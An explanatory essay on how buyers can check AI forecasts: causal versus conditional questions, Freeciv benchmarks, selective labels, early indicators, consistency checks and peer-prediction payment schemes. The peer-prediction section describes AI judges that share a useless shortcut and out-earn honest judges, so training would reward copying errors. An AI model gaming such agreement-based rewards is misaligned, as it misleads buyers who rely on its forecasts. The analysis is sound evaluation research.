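Buyers often want to know what would happen if they did something, which is a conditional question ("If X happens, how likely is Y?"). According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year ago that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, apparently because they did not fully understand the concept. An early version of *ForecastBench: A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024) reported a similar weakness on questions that combined two events. Experts who spoke to Alexander thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters on conditional questions, but they expect gradual improvement. The institute is preparing a new test.

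A correct conditional forecast can still mislead the buyer. Suppose 50 of the manufacturer's 100 suppliers are struggling. A phone call cuts a struggling supplier's chance of delivering late from 60% to 50%, and any other supplier's from 10% to 5%. The manufacturer's staff can often tell which suppliers are struggling, so they phone 40 of those and only 10 of the others.

About 41% of the suppliers a manager phones will be late, against 20% of those the manager doesn't phone. A forecaster who knows nothing else about a supplier should therefore answer 41% to "If you phone, how likely is a late delivery?" and 20% to "If you don't?" Both answers are right, but a manager who took the difference as the effect of phoning would stop making calls that help every supplier. The causal forecast for the same suppliers is 27.5% late with a call and 35% without.

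Forecasters can narrow the gap by splitting the question. For suppliers in difficulty alone, a good forecaster would say 50% with a call and 60% without, and that difference is the true effect. Ten yes-or-no factors would produce 1,024 combinations, too many for human forecasters but manageable for an AI. At least one company does something like this, though Alexander reports no studies of how well it works. Splitting the question fails if the staff choose whom to phone for reasons the forecaster doesn't know.

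Causal forecasts are hard to test because the manufacturer either phones a supplier or doesn't, and sees only the result of what it did. The Forecasting Research Institute gets around this with Freeciv, a free strategy game in which civilisations build cities, trade and fight. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) gives a model a report on a game at turn 60 and asks about later turns. The researchers can also copy the saved game, change one thing, such as adding 500 gold to a treasury, and play on, so there is an outcome both with and without the change.

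Replaying the same position many times with different random numbers would also show roughly how often an event happens from there, so a single forecast of 30% could be checked. Lee and colleagues propose this as future work.

The early results are poor. *CivWorldBench* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 475 Freeciv worlds, asking them to predict how much an edit to the game would change later events. Most models got the direction right more often than chance, but in the main setting, nine of the eleven had total errors at least 30% larger than if they had always predicted no effect. Claude Opus 5 came closest to that baseline but was still 8% worse.

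Models changed their forecasts about as much for dummy edits as for real ones, so they were overreacting to being told that something had changed. Skill at ordinary forecasting did not prevent this. GLM-5.3 predicted the game's quantities best but was worse than most of the others at predicting which direction an edit would move them.

Freeciv is much simpler than the real world, and its computer opponents follow fixed rules. Lee and colleagues caution that skill in the game may not carry over to situations with adaptive human opponents. Alexander hopes only that the gap between ordinary and causal forecasting will be about the same size in the game as in the real world.

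### When the decision hides or changes the outcome

Suppose an employer asks an AI how likely each of 200 applicants is to do well in a job, then hires the 100 with the highest ratings. The AI gives those 100 people an 80% chance on average, and 80 of them do well. It gives the 100 rejected applicants a 30% chance on average. The AI's record would look the same whether 30 or 60 of them would have done well, because the employer never sees them do the job. Himabindu Lakkaraju, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues called this the selective labels problem in 2017.

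The employer can find out by hiring some rejected applicants at random. If the true figure is 60% and the AI's estimate is 30%, about 20 hires would usually reveal the error. Hiring people this way is expensive, but the manufacturer could run the same test cheaply by placing small trial orders with suppliers it would otherwise turn down.

Differences between human decision-makers can also provide evidence. If an employer assigns applicants to managers at random, a lenient manager hires some people whom a strict one would have rejected, and their performance shows whether rejecting them would have been a mistake. An employer that replaces all its managers with one AI loses this evidence.

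In other cases the buyer sees the outcome, but the forecast has changed it. Suppose hospital software correctly gives each of 100 patients a 40% chance of developing sepsis. Doctors treat them all early, which prevents half of the cases, so only 20 patients develop it. The software now appears to have predicted twice the true risk. If the hospital lowers the forecast for such patients to 20%, and doctors treat only those above 30%, these patients will no longer be treated early and 40 in every 100 will develop sepsis. A forecast can also help cause the outcome it predicts, for example when a warning that a supplier may go bankrupt causes its customers to leave.

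*Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* describes the obvious remedy of asking how likely the event is if nobody acts. That question never resolves if somebody acts. The manufacturer could instead ask for two probabilities for each supplier, one with a phone call and one without, and score the one that matches what it did. But if a service always gives 90% for the case without a call, the manufacturer will always call and never be able to score that forecast.

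The manufacturer can prevent this by not calling a randomly chosen tenth of the suppliers it would otherwise phone. It loses a little on those deliveries and gets outcomes for both kinds of forecast. A hospital could hardly withhold sepsis alarms it believed in, but it could introduce new software in randomly chosen wards first and compare them with the rest.

### Early indicators

A buyer who can't wait until 2050 to check a forecast can ask about something that happens sooner. Suppose a forecaster thinks a supplier has a 20% chance of going bankrupt by 2050 and a 25% chance of losing its biggest customer by 2028. The forecaster thinks the bankruptcy risk would rise to 50% if the supplier loses that customer and fall to 10% if it doesn't.

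The forecaster's expected Brier score on the bankruptcy question is 0.16 now. After 2028 it will be

$$0.25 \times 0.25 + 0.75 \times 0.09 = 0.13.$$

Learning the indicator therefore removes 0.03 of the expected error, about 19% of what learning the final answer would remove.

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, used a similar measure to look for good indicators of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They interviewed 24 people, mostly experts on AI and existential risk, and turned their suggestions into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how much each answer would change their minds. Among questions resolving by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting platforms. But the best question overall was only about 6% as informative as knowing the final answer, and the best question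 from the platforms was 0.3% as informative.

These figures are the forecasters' own estimates of how much they would learn, so they may be wrong in the same way as the long-term forecasts. In the bankruptcy example, a buyer in 2028 can score the 25%, but the 50% and the 10%, which connect the lost customer to the bankruptcy, remain unchecked until 2050.

Such a connection failed in a well-known medical case. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are a sign of higher risk, so doctors in the 1980s prescribed drugs that suppressed them. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial found that two of these drugs suppressed the irregular beats but more than doubled the death rate.

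### Checking forecasts against each other

A buyer can test some forecasts immediately by asking related questions and checking whether the answers fit together. If an AI gives a supplier a 30% chance of going bankrupt by 2050 and an 80% chance of surviving until then, the two add up to 110%, so at least one must be wrong. Lowering them to 25% and 75% improves the total Brier score by 0.005 whether or not the supplier goes bankrupt.

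*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) scores forecasters by how much a trader could be sure of winning by betting against their contradictory probabilities. Its software generates related questions, including combinations such as whether a particular candidate will win an election and economic growth will exceed 3.5%. On questions that later resolved, forecasters with fewer contradictions tended to have better Brier scores.

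Long-range forecasts can be checked for consistency across time periods, because risk accumulates. A steady 20% risk every five years becomes 36% over ten years and 67% over 25. Tetlock and colleagues found that most people who gave a five-year risk of at least 10% raised it too little for longer periods. The nuclear specialists, who were also more accurate, came closest to the steady-risk formula. However, a risk can fall over time, so a departure from the formula isn't always a mistake.

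An ignorant forecaster can easily pass these checks. Forecaster X could say that every supplier has a 30% chance of being late and a 70% chance of being on time, and never contradict itself. Even within one model, consistency and accuracy don't always improve together. Chandak and colleagues' model became more accurate in training but less consistent about opposite events. A buyer can use contradictions to reject forecasts, but consistency alone is a weak reason to accept them.

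### Paying judges to agree

Economists have also designed payment schemes that check one judge's answer against another's. In 2005 Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed peer prediction, which pays people according to how well their reports predict someone else's.

Suppose the manufacturer wants to know which of its rejected suppliers would have delivered late, which it can never observe. Half of them would have. Two judges study each supplier separately, and each one's reading of the evidence is right 80% of the time. The manufacturer pays each judge 1 dollar whenever their answers match. A judge whose evidence points to "late" knows that the other judge will probably have found the same thing. The chance of that is

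$$0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68.$$

Answering "late" therefore earns 68 cents on average, while answering "on time" earns 32 cents. If the other judge is honest, the honest answer earns more, even though nobody ever learns the truth.

The judges could instead earn the full dollar by both answering "late" every time. A later version of the method, by Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh in 2013, prevents this by subtracting the rate at which the judges' answers match on different suppliers. Judges who always say "late" match 100% of the time on the same supplier and on different ones, so they earn nothing. Honest judges match 68% of the time on the same supplier and 50% on different ones, so they earn 18 cents.

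Now suppose both judges are AI models that learned the same useless shortcut from similar training data. They answer "late" whenever a supplier's website looks shabby. Half of the websites do, and the models' answers match 95% of the time. A website's appearance has nothing to do with deliveries, so the models are right only half the time. Each earns 95 − 50 = 45 cents, two and a half times what the informed judges earned.

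The reward also discourages improvement. A model that ignored the websites and studied the suppliers properly would match a shortcut model only 50% of the time and receive nothing. If the manufacturer trained its models on this reward, they would learn to copy each other's mistake.

Other methods, such as Dražen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004), have the same weakness. The truth serum asks judges for an answer and for a prediction of how many others will give it, then rewards answers that are more common than the judges predicted. In the honest example, if a supplier would really have been late, 80% of a large group of judges would say so, but on average they would predict that only about 61% would. "Late" is more common than predicted, so it wins. Among models that share the website shortcut, the shortcut's answer would win for the same reason.

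Reciprocal scoring, which Ezra Karger, Joshua Monrad, Barbara Mellers and Tetlock described in 2021, pays forecasters for predicting the median forecast of another skilled group. If the other group is trying to find the truth, the best way to predict its median is to look for the truth too. On questions that did resolve, forecasters paid this way were about as accurate as those paid with a proper score. That is encouraging, but the method depends on forecasters having varied knowledge, as the people in this study did.

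Siddarth Srinivasan, Karger and Yiling Chen proposed a self-resolving prediction market in 2023. Forecasters take turns, and the market closes at random. Most of them are paid according to how close they came to the final forecast, which stands in for the truth because the last forecaster has seen the most information. If all the forecasters share a blind spot, the final forecast will reflect it.

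There is some evidence that AI models share errors. *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024) reports that twelve models gave "yes" an average probability of 57% on 31 questions, but only 14 resolved "yes". This result alone is weak evidence, because luck would produce a gap that large about one time in eight. The newer studies are more worrying. Merrill and colleagues found that capable models from different companies set the top of their ranges too high on the same kinds of series, and most models tested on edited Freeciv games overreacted to the edits.

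Buyers can measure how often judges make the same mistakes on questions with known outcomes. If two judges are each wrong on 20% of questions and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong on about 4%. If both are wrong on the same 15%, the second judge adds little, so their agreement is a poor reward. The manufacturer could run this check on the suppliers it accepted, though the judges may share other mistakes about the ones it rejected.
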